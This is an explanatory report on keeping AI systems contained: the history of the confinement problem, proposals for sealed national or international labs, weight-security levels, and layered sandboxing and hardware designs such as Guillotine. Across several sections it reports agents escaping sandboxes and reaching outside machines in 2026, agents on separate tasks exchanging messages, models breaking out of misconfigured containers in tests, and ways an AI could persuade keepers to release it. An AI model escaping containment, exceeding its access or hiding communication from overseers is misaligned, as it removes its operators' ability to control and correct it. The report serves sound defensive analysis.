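# Keeping an AI System in a Closed Facility, and What Happens When Its Outputs Leave

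## What it means to keep an AI system closed

Keeping an AI system closed means running it inside a secured environment that few people may enter and little may leave. The environment can be one locked-down computer or a whole guarded site with the developers inside it. AI companies already practise a mild version when they use a new model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Some proposals go much further. All of these approaches face the same difficulty, which is that people build capable systems to use their answers. People and programs usually act on those answers outside the secured environment, where its controls have little effect.

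### One model on one cluster

An imaginary company has trained a new *model*, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers rather than on rules somebody wrote. Training adjusts those numbers, called *weights*, repeatedly until the program performs well enough. The weights are files. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. The company keeps its weights on a cluster, several thousand linked machines in a data centre, and forty researchers have accounts on it.

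On its own, the model only turns text into more text. To make it do work, the researchers run it in a loop. The model writes a command, an ordinary program executes it on the cluster and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. A model that acts this way over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, is an *agent*.

A researcher asks the agent to speed up a slow data-processing program. To keep the agent from deleting her colleagues' files, she runs it in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything else. This sandbox lets the agent read and write in only one folder. Sandboxes are software and can have bugs, so a more cautious company could also remove every network connection between the cluster and the outside, which creates an *air gap*. Data can still leave, for instance on a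 drive in somebody's pocket. Data leaving a protected environment by any route is called *egress*.

Two hours later the agent has written eighty lines of code. The code is an *output*, the term for anything the system produces, such as an answer, a file, a command or a design. The researcher copies it into the company's main product, and the following week it is running on machines the model never had access to. This makes the product an *adjacent system*, the term for any model, program, store or organisation that takes in the contained system's outputs. The closed environment now has effects outside itself, although nobody broke a rule and nothing malfunctioned.

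### Theft and escape

People who want AI systems closed want to protect the model from theft and to protect everyone else from its escape, two dangers that are easy to confuse. In a theft, a spy, a criminal or a disgruntled employee takes the weights and runs the model elsewhere, without the company's safeguards. In an escape, the system itself acts outside its environment in ways that its operators did not authorise.

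Some measures help prevent both theft of the model's weights and escape by the agent. The weights of a large model take up a great deal of storage, so a daily cap on outbound data would slow down either a thief or an agent trying to copy them out. Other measures help with only one of these aims. Background checks on staff won't stop an agent from exploiting a fault in its sandbox, while an engineer could carry the weights out on a hard drive even if the sandbox were perfect. The two aims can also conflict, because catching an agent's misbehaviour requires people to read what it does, and each additional reader has an account that an outsider could steal.

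### Four boundaries

"Closed" can refer to several kinds of limits on an AI system, which this report divides into four boundaries of its own rather than following a standard scheme. The *network boundary* limits which machines the system can reach. The *copy boundary* limits where the weights and any models derived from them exist. The *access boundary* limits who may use the system, and the *effect boundary* limits what its outputs change outside. A *closed configuration* is the arrangement of machine, network, staff and rules that keeps a system's copies, actions and users within a set boundary. It can enforce one of the four boundaries strictly and leave another wide open.

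A company can restrict who uses a model and still fail to keep the model inside its network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company kept for internal use was the main driver of a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By that account, the model could reach other people's computers even though the public could not use it.

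Even if the imaginary cluster is behind a genuine air gap, an employee could walk out with the weights on a set of drives. The network boundary would be intact, because the model on the cluster still couldn't reach any outside machine, but the copy boundary would be gone. The company could also lose the copy boundary less visibly, by collecting a million of the model's answers, training a smaller model on them (*distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another) and selling the smaller model. It would then be selling something derived from the original files, even though those files never moved.

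An outsider could also log in with a stolen password and spend a weekend questioning the model. Only the access boundary fails in this case, because no copy of the model leaves and the model doesn't reach any new machine.

The eighty lines of code show how the effect boundary can fail while everything else holds. If they contain a mistake, the product breaks for every customer, but an inspection of the cluster would find nothing wrong. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong considered an extreme version of this case, the oracle, which in this literature means a confined AI that can only answer questions. He thought oracles were strictly safer than general AI systems and that developers could add many further precautions. But he did not consider them particularly safe, because the people asking the questions could still be trapped or manipulated, or could simply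 come to depend on the answers. Good answers can create that dependence without any attack or malfunction.

A company could in principle shut the other three boundaries completely, but any system that people consult will have some effects outside. It is therefore more useful to ask which effects get through and who checks them.

### Confinement and containment

Barrett and Baum (2016) distinguish confinement from containment in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. The paper presents a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster, for an AI that becomes far more intelligent than people and takes control from them. It defines confinement as any measure built into the AI system that restricts its ability to affect the rest of the world. The system includes both software and hardware, including cameras, screens and robot arms, and one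 example of confinement is a metal box that blocks the machine's radio emissions. Containment includes confinement as well as measures in the outside world, such as other AI systems that hold the first one in check.

Both definitions set a very high threshold for failure. Barrett and Baum count a measure as successful as long as the AI does not gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. By that standard, a model that breaks into another company's servers has not defeated its containment. The threshold suits a paper about global catastrophe but is not much use for judging a data centre, so the rest of this report drops it and keeps only the distinction between inside and outside measures. *Confinement* means measures built into the system and its housing that limit what it can affect, and *containment*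 means confinement together with measures taken in the world outside.

On the imaginary cluster, the sandbox is confinement. If the product team tests the eighty lines before shipping them, that is containment, and whether it works doesn't depend on how good the sandbox was. Barrett and Baum mention in a footnote that the rest of society can take its own measures, but say they do not model them. That omission is reasonable in a paper about a machine seizing control, but it leaves out most of what matters once outputs are in ordinary use.

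Some researchers have argued that connecting an AI to the world could make it safer in some circumstances. Barrett and Baum reply in another footnote that a disconnected AI would still count as confined in those circumstances, because confinement does not necessarily increase safety.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) state in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that they use "AI boxing", "AI containment" and "AI confinement" to mean the same thing. Other authors distinguish between them, so readers need to check how each paper uses the terms.

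### From Lampson's note to the summer of 2026

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem before there were AI systems that needed confining. A customer gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns, and needs to be sure that the program will not pass the data on to its owner. Lampson wrote that designers of the time usually concentrated on unauthorised access. They knew how to stop a program from reading data without permission, but the customer also needs to stop it from leaking data it is allowed to read. If the program does its job badly, the customer can see the wrong results and complain, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

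Lampson's simplest answer was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He thought this would be sufficient but "quite impractical", because it forbids even innocent-looking requests to the operating system, which can carry information out. He therefore proposed a weaker rule, called transitivity, under which a confined program may call a program that the customer does not trust only if that program is confined as well. The operating system must be trustworthy and must block every path by which data might leave, including covert channels, which are paths that were never meant to carry information. Lampson argued that this was possible, though he doubted that any rigorous method would find every such path in a system of even moderate complexity.

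Lampson applied transitivity only to the programs that a system calls. If it also applied to the programs that take in the system's output, the company's product would have to go into the sandbox with the agent. So would anything that takes in the product's output, and there is no obvious place to stop.

Lampson also required that a confined program be memoryless, unable to carry information from one call to the next. An agent that keeps notes between tasks violates that condition. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points to deeper differences. Lampson's program has a specification that people can in principle check it against, but a learnt agent generally has no complete specification, so nobody can check it exhaustively. An ordinary program also has no reason to leak the most damaging item in a customer's file first, whereas an agent capable of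 strategy might select exactly that item. Schroeder de Witt concludes that limiting how much information gets out no longer guarantees a limit on the harm.

Writers on advanced AI wanted to protect everyone outside the machine, and they worried about its influence on people as much as about data. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a few years, he suggested, the prisoner would surely come up with advice that incidentally led to their release. Discussion turned to the "AI box", sealed hardware with a single text channel to its keepers, after Eliezer Yudkowsky began staging role-played trials in 2002 to test whether a keeper could resist being talked into opening it.

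Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's confinement problem to AI. He tried to state the problem formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He hoped only that the protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligent system while people enjoyed the benefits. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

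In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy gave the box a more ordinary purpose, as a safe place to test artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that performs about as well as people at most intellectual tasks, and a prudent team would test such a system heavily before using it. In guidelines published the following year, the three wrote that containment is not a long-term solution. They saw it as a tool for developing systems that are safe because they have learned what people value and do not resist correction.

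For the guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They argued that an air gap would not be enough either, because it does not protect the tests or the monitoring from interference, or the hardware from lasting modification. They reported that essentially no work existed on stopping an AGI from tampering with data and breaking through to the internet, though they expected ordinary cybersecurity methods to reduce the risk substantially.

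All of this concerned machines that did not exist yet, and the 2017 guidelines were written mainly for laboratory tests in which physical disconnection was possible. In July 2026, agents got out of real tests, partly by exploiting faults in infrastructure that they shared with other work. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers regarded this as the first real-world case of loss of control, and that the immediate consequences were limited. By the start of September, Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside. The Associated Press, in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), listed further episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them only attempts.

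How much of this counts as "loss of control" is debatable. The Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’* that a United Nations scientific panel used the phrase for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, so the answer depends heavily on how "reliably" is interpreted. The Associated Press also noted that industry critics attribute many of the episodes to security lapses at the companies rather than to anything new about the machines. If the critics are right, better engineering should fix most of the problem, but if the agents' growing skill is the larger cause, a fix that works for one model may not work for its successor.

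## Housing the system and its developers in one secured site

One way to keep agents from getting out through infrastructure shared with other work is to build a separate, guarded site for the dangerous work and its developers. People proposed versions of this years before the incidents of 2026. Some feared that nobody would be able to control the system, while others feared that a rival country would steal it.

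### The island and MAGIC

Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, described the idea in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the Financial Times in April 2023. In his thought experiment, the Island, experts trying to build a superintelligent system would work in an air-gapped enclosure with the best security people can build. Governments would outlaw all other attempts. Companies could sell such a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. Narrower AI would stay outside the Island, under rules like those for new medicines.

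Hogarth's precedent was CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run jointly. CERN shows that governments can take expensive research out of the market and pay for it together. But it is a poor precedent for the rest of the plan, because CERN publishes its results and no law stops anyone else from building a collider.

Six months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institutional version of the island with four characteristics. MAGIC would be exclusive, as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would be safety-focused, building systems that are safe by design. It would be secure, among the most heavily protected facilities on Earth. It would also be collective, with member states supporting it and sharing the benefits.

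Exclusivity depends on counting the computation used in training. Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and inspectors can find the chips that perform them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning any outside training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is about the number used to train the largest model of 2022, according to Hogarth's figures. Member states would make cloud companies refuse larger jobs, and would later track chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out.

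Inside, researchers would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only after succeeding. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough, however long that took. Staff would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Anyone who leaked information could go to prison, and anyone who left could not take up similar work elsewhere. Singapore is one suggested location.

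The MAGIC proposal does not discuss whether the worldwide ban is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. This is a large omission, because without the ban MAGIC would just be a slow laboratory among others.

### National projects and a company with nothing to sell

Other proposals would give the site to one country. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become so important militarily that the United States would run some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

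*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what it would take to secure such a project. Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers and researchers at the leading laboratories. They also visited a working data centre with former special forces soldiers. Based on that visit, they estimated that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. They add that this weakness had a cheap fix, but that there were others.

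The supply chain would be harder to fix. Most transformer substations in the United States contain Chinese-made parts. A single Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that supervise a server even when it is switched off. A hostile state could tamper with such parts before installation. Harris and Harris were told that screening on arrival is not enough against an attacker who controls much of the supply chain. They think moving production to America or its allies would take years.

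Foreign pressure on staff is a separate problem. A senior researcher at one laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of such laboratories' researchers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris report that China's government pressures people through relatives who still live in China. But excluding all of these researchers would deprive the project of many of its best people. Harris and Harris instead propose a faster and more thorough clearance process and the expansion of an existing scheme through which US national laboratories hire foreigners.

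Much of this is impossible to check because the sources are mostly anonymous and long passages are blacked out. The report's claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory relies on these interviews and a few public cases.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. had a private version of the plan. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its first and only product. The company would release nothing before then, so that commercial pressure could not hurry it. The plan didn't require anyone else to stop. By November 2025 Sutskever had softened it, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, partly because people struggle to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He still saw advantages in staying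 out of the market, but said that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would release it in stages.

### Whether the work will fit in one place

The case for a closed site needs four premises, though none of these authors sets them out in quite this way. The first is that someone can gather the dangerous work in one place, and the second is that they can secure that place. The third is that work elsewhere stops or stays well behind, and the fourth is that the benefits can leave the site without the danger.

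Gathering the hardware looks feasible. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably about 30, could assemble enough of them.

Knowledge of how to build AI systems is much harder to gather in one site than the weights are. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, while weights can sit in one file. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Moving several hundred researchers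 to a secured site also does not contain what their former colleagues already know.

Hausenloy and colleagues support a secured site but concede that researchers would not need to move to wherever the hardware is, and they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative to a single location. Each additional laboratory adds a perimeter to guard and a link between sites that a spy could attack. But if there is only one site, an attacker who disables it stops everything. Given the earlier estimate of what an attacker could do to one data centre with $30,000, this is a serious objection to putting all of a country's advanced AI, or the world's, in one place.

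### Whether anyone can secure the place

Most discussion of AI security uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
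|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, sweeps of the premises for hidden devices |
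| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, rigorous routine inspection of devices |

The scale is least certain for the most capable attackers. RAND found that experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do, because states' best operations rarely become public.

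An island or a national project would need SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes what that would involve. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The computers and everyone who uses them would be in "red zones", sealed rooms built to an adapted version of the American standard for handling secret intelligence. Red zones would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. People would enter through a pair of interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

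Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels. Candidates for the top two levels would be interviewed, as would their references. Only people at the top level could enter a red zone without an escort, and even they could never be there alone. They would be monitored intensively, and some restrictions would continue after they left the job. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest private approximation of a government clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough. It may well not be, because a company can't consult intelligence files on a job applicant.

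Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also conclude that companies need governments. They drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. They write that the laboratories face attacks from states that no company can handle alone, and that some defences cost more than a company can justify commercially. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could bring the firm business. The point about cost is still plausible, because a spy agency can spend a billion dollars to steal a model without expecting a profit.

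Outsiders know little about how secure the laboratories are today because companies do not publish their security levels, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. One of the few detailed accounts dates from April 2025, when an expert who often works with the laboratories told Harris and Harris that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and that getting there would take 18 months to two years and a massive investment. A company that began that month would reach SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027. Moving to SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. A former state hacker said existing clusters were "not even close to being close".

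Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic have since contributed to the SL5 draft. The draft aims to give companies the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is a sensible aim for firms that worry about losing speed, but models could improve for years before anyone uses the option. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, says that security staff at major laboratories tell him China has probably penetrated their laboratories already. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, adds that the laboratories hold back on stronger measures because these would slow them down against competitors. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, but it fits what Harris and Harris heard.

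Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as an example of secrecy on this scale. It is an odd example, because Soviet intelligence knew about the bomb before the public learned of it in August 1945, when the United States used it. Klaus Fuchs and others had passed on the design from inside the laboratory at Los Alamos.

All five levels concern theft, and the 2024 report covers only theft of the weights. Hogarth mainly feared a system that its makers could not control, and MAGIC is mainly about the same danger. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against the two dangers to overlap substantially, but their draft contains no measure aimed specifically at a system that works against its owners. A site could implement every measure in the draft without anyone having tested whether the site can contain the system.

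### Whether the rest of the world stops or falls behind

A closed site does little good if somebody builds the same system elsewhere a few months later. The site's supporters can ban outside work or try to stay so far ahead that it doesn't matter.

Staying ahead of open models, whose weights anyone can download, looks difficult. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. At that pace, a dangerous ability that appears on the site in January would be available to everyone by about May.

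A sealed site would probably have a longer lead than that. Outsiders can only compare models they can test, so the estimate likely misses models that companies keep for internal use. Makers of open models can also distil closed ones, which they could not do with a model that outsiders can't query. If these effects tripled the lead, the site would have a year, but MAGIC's researchers are supposed to wait for a proof of safety, however long that takes. Theft of the model could also erase the lead in an afternoon.

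MAGIC therefore depends on its ban, which is based on a computation limit. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. According to Harris and Harris, the Chinese company DeepSeek combined three fairly simple techniques and became more than ten times as efficient. A gain of that size would let an outsider stay under MAGIC's limit while training a model that used to need 10²⁵ operations. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and would lower the limit over time. They admit that if strong models become small and cheap enough, monitoring by computation may stop working. Well before then, the falling limit would restrict ordinary companies and universities, and support for the ban would presumably drop. A limit on new training also would not recall the open models that people have already downloaded.

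This is the weakest of the four premises. A lead of months is too short for the patient research the island was meant to protect, and the ban that could make it long enough does not exist.

### Whether the benefits can come out alone

MAGIC's first products would be scientific results. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and perhaps cures for diseases. Such results cost almost nothing to copy, so every member state could have them. General-purpose systems would follow once the researchers judged them safe. The consortium would have to verify that each output was harmless before releasing it, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how. Hogarth asks for proof that the system is safe but doesn't say what would count as proof.

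A result that looks harmless, even one from safety research, can also be dangerous in other hands. MAGIC would try, among other methods, to achieve the same ability with smaller "black boxes", the parts of a model whose workings nobody understands. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that the same methods could make the largest models far more capable. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. That is prudent, but it makes the promise of a collective project harder to keep.

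Closing the site also removes a source of evidence about safety, because its developers would have to learn from tests alone what other developers learn partly from use. The MAGIC paper shows how unpredictable current models are by quoting the head of Anthropic, who said that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. The remark also counts against the paper's own plan, because a sealed site has perhaps a few thousand users, most of them experts who behave nothing like the public. Sutskever's change of mind supports the same objection.

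The commercial case for release may weaken, though. Thiergart and colleagues expect that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, a company will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A closed site could then cover its costs while releasing very little, but the rest of the world would also get little from it.

### Power, secrecy and rivals

Even if all four premises held, many people would not want the site. Whoever ran the world's only advanced AI laboratory would control something nobody else could match or easily inspect. Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree. They want rules like those for launching nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use the system alone. The comparison is imperfect because a launch is one rare and unmistakable decision, while a laboratory would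 use its system thousands of times a day.

MAGIC proposes spreading ownership by treaty. It would let many countries join the ban but, for security reasons, far fewer take part in the most advanced research. A government that joined only the ban would give up its own programme and still have to trust the participating countries' account of what the site was doing.

Secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check whether the site is secure. Some of what Harris and Harris know about bad security came from employees who spoke to outsiders without their company's approval. Under MAGIC's rules, employees who revealed protected information could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a single centralised programme might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups would. They could fairly reply that the independent groups are now mostly racing each other, but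 that doesn't give the site's staff a way to warn the public.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival countries left out of a national superintelligence project would see it as a threat to their survival. These rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, at first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. The three expect the threat of sabotage to restrain everyone, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

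Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun. They agree that sabotage is likely, and describe how China might first copy an American laboratory's work and then cripple the laboratory. They propose making attacks traceable, so that the attacker has to fear retaliation. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues also ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority. Deterrence doesn't remove the original danger, because if the project would give one country a permanent advantage, its rivals might reasonably prefer the risk of retaliation to the certainty of losing. MAGIC's solution is better on this point because it would include both China and the United States, though only if both agreed to sign.

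### Stopping the work instead

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 keep the ban without the secured site. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A month later researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also a non-profit, published a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as MAGIC's, with no exemption for any laboratory. Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes how such limits could be enforced, including with chips that need regular remote permission to keep running above a certain speed and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

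MAGIC is almost the same as a complete ban on very large training runs, except that it exempts one laboratory. Under a complete ban, nobody would have to secure a superintelligence project against the world's best spies or decide what may safely leave it. Inspection would also be simpler because any very large training run would be a violation, whereas under MAGIC each government has to satisfy itself that the exempt laboratory is doing what it claims.

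A complete halt would give up, or at least postpone, the medicines and other benefits. It would also limit safety research to models below the threshold, which may not behave like the ones people are worried about. A halt would depend even more on being able to stop outside work, since no protected laboratory would be ahead if somebody cheated. Governments would still have to guard the weights of powerful models that already exist.

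Reed quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, as saying that fewer than ten people could probably bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. Irving's group includes company heads, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He may be right about starting a slowdown, but keeping it going would take inspectors, chip records and the cooperation of whoever holds those jobs ten years later. An island would need all of these too.

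## Isolating the machine

Engineers contain the AI system with a network boundary made of several layers of software and hardware, each of which depends on the one beneath it. Guards and locked doors at a secured site mainly keep people out.

### Six layers

On the imaginary cluster, the agent's model usually runs on GPUs, chips that perform many simple operations at once, while the commands it writes run in a sandbox on another machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed its testing software around this split. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a controlling program that sits outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. An agent that gets out of such a sandbox can affect more machines, but the escape does not itself move the model's weights.

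The innermost layer is the *process*, a running program with its own area of memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which files and network connections each process can use. A process-level sandbox has the kernel deny nearly every request the process makes, so the sandbox is no more secure than the kernel.

A *container* bundles a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine. Containers on one machine still share its kernel, and a fault in the kernel can expose all of them. *Application Container Security Guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017), a draft for the American standards agency NIST, therefore recommends that containers sharing a kernel all have the same sensitivity.

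A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a *hypervisor* divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that puts each coding agent in a small virtual machine, so an agent that took over its own kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor. This protection fails if the hypervisor or the shared processor has an exploitable fault.

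The hypervisor runs on the *host*, the physical machine. The host's firmware, the built-in software that starts before the operating system, could undermine every layer above it. Souppaya and colleagues suggest storing a record of the expected firmware, software and settings in protected hardware, and checking the actual ones against it before each start. The check is useless if somebody tampered with the protected hardware before delivery.

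*Network rules* limit which other machines the host can contact. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company's research clusters blocked all outgoing traffic except to a list of approved destinations. Such a list works only if the approved services cannot be used for other purposes.

The outermost layer is physical separation, or an air gap. It works even if all the network software fails, as long as nobody reconnects the cable.

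These layers also need correct settings. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that advanced models, when told to try, reliably got out of containers that had common configuration mistakes, although none solved the hardest scenarios. AISI had put each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so models that escaped the container were still confined to the virtual machine.

Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers has a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault the agent can use. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same password store, a single fault in the store can open all of them, and the chance that all three fail rises to about one in ten. One of the lessons OpenAI listed after the July 2026 incident was that security controls must be "robust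 and independent of one another".

Alarms make the layers more valuable. Babcock and colleagues point out that without alarms, an agent can keep its progress after each failed attempt. If an alarm stops the agent when it breaks through the first layer, the agent has to start again.

Stronger isolation layers tend to be slower, which matters when researchers need thousands of sandboxes. In a talk reported by The Stack, an OpenAI engineer, Bhardwaj, described starting sandboxes rapidly while models search for a solution, as well as long-running agents that researchers can save, restore and branch. A delay of a few seconds per sandbox, trivial for one experiment, would significantly slow a whole training run.

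### Guillotine

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor as the programs it supervises, and its work can leave traces in the shared hardware that those programs may be able to detect. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor, and new hardware to run it on, that would remove this sharing. The design is intended for a model that studies its confinement in order to escape. It would enclose the model itself, whereas AISI's sandbox encloses only the model's actions.

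A processor contains several cores, each able to run a program independently. In Guillotine, some cores run only the model and others run only the supervisor. The model's cores have no wiring to the supervisor's memory, so no software fault could let the model read it directly. The supervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, run them one instruction at a time, or switch them off.

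The supervisor also locks the memory that holds the model's program, so the model cannot alter its program or add new machine code. This is meant to prevent it from rewriting itself into something more capable. Mickens and colleagues mention similar locks for the memory that holds weights. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its notes and on whatever it reads. These have to remain changeable for the agent to do any work, so the locks would stop only some kinds of self-improvement.

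The model has no direct access to disks, network cards or GPUs. Instead, it places a request in a shared area of memory. The supervisor inspects the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable and returns the result. This lets the supervisor record or change everything that goes in or out. Since GPUs do most of a model's calculations, the supervisor would have to handle a very large number of requests. The paper reports no measurements of how much this would slow the model down.

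The design also does not specify how the supervisor would recognise an unreasonable request. Mickens and colleagues sketch some possible detectors of misbehaviour but treat the detector as a "black box" that someone else supplies. This is the biggest gap in the design, because the supervisor can easily block a forbidden network address but would struggle to spot a subtly flawed engineering drawing, which looks much like a good one.

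If the detector or the administrators raise an alarm, Guillotine can move through six levels of isolation. At the first level, standard, the model uses its supervised connections normally. At the second, probation, it has fewer connections or is monitored more closely. The third level cuts every connection but leaves the model's cores running so that people can examine them. The fourth shuts down the machines and disconnects their cables, and the fifth damages the cables so that somebody must replace them. The sixth destroys the equipment, for instance by fire or flooding.

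Mickens and colleagues compare these physical fail-safes to those in nuclear power plants and aircraft. One shared principle is that a fault should lead to a shutdown. The supervisor and a separate control console exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

Seven administrators control the console. They need five votes to loosen the isolation and three to tighten it. A model that had won over four administrators could not get itself released, and the remaining three could still tighten its isolation. If it won over five, they could release it, and the other two could not tighten its isolation. Taken literally, the rule would also let any three administrators order the destruction of the data centre, so a foreign saboteur would need to recruit or deceive only three people.

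Many of the parts already exist. Researchers have mathematically proved that certain small kernels and hypervisors, including seL4, are free of several kinds of error. Apple's devices lock the memory that holds the core of their operating system. Computers can prove to a remote checker which software they are running, and commercial security devices can enforce votes among administrators. The processor with separate cores, the complete supervisor, the equipment for destroying a data centre and the laws that would make companies use all this are only proposals.

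Guillotine is mostly a design for a guarded connection, with an air gap available in an emergency. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, has described it as "air-gapped", which is misleading because at the standard level the model can exchange data with the outside through the supervisor.

### What the containment guidelines ask for

*The AGI Containment Problem* sets six requirements for a container, covering both keeping the system inside and making the test results trustworthy. Few companies describe their clusters in enough detail to compare them with these requirements, so the rough assessment below relies mainly on two sources. These are what OpenAI published about the July incident and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes the safeguards it added afterwards.

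| Requirement | How far large AI clusters met it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No unintended inputs or outputs | Not met at OpenAI in July, when agents reached the internet. OpenAI has since added network controls |
| Logs that the system cannot falsify | Partly met where the controlling program runs outside the sandbox, as in AISI's design |
| Reliable checks that can stop the system | Partly met. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using training and tests of its stronger models, but raising an alert and deciding whether to stop can take 30 minutes each |
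| The same result when researchers repeat a run | Rarely met exactly, because large GPU jobs tend to vary slightly and outside services change |
| A clean reset after each test | Easy for a sandbox, harder for firmware and shared storage |
| No communication between separate tests | Not met at OpenAI in July, when agents on different tasks exchanged messages |

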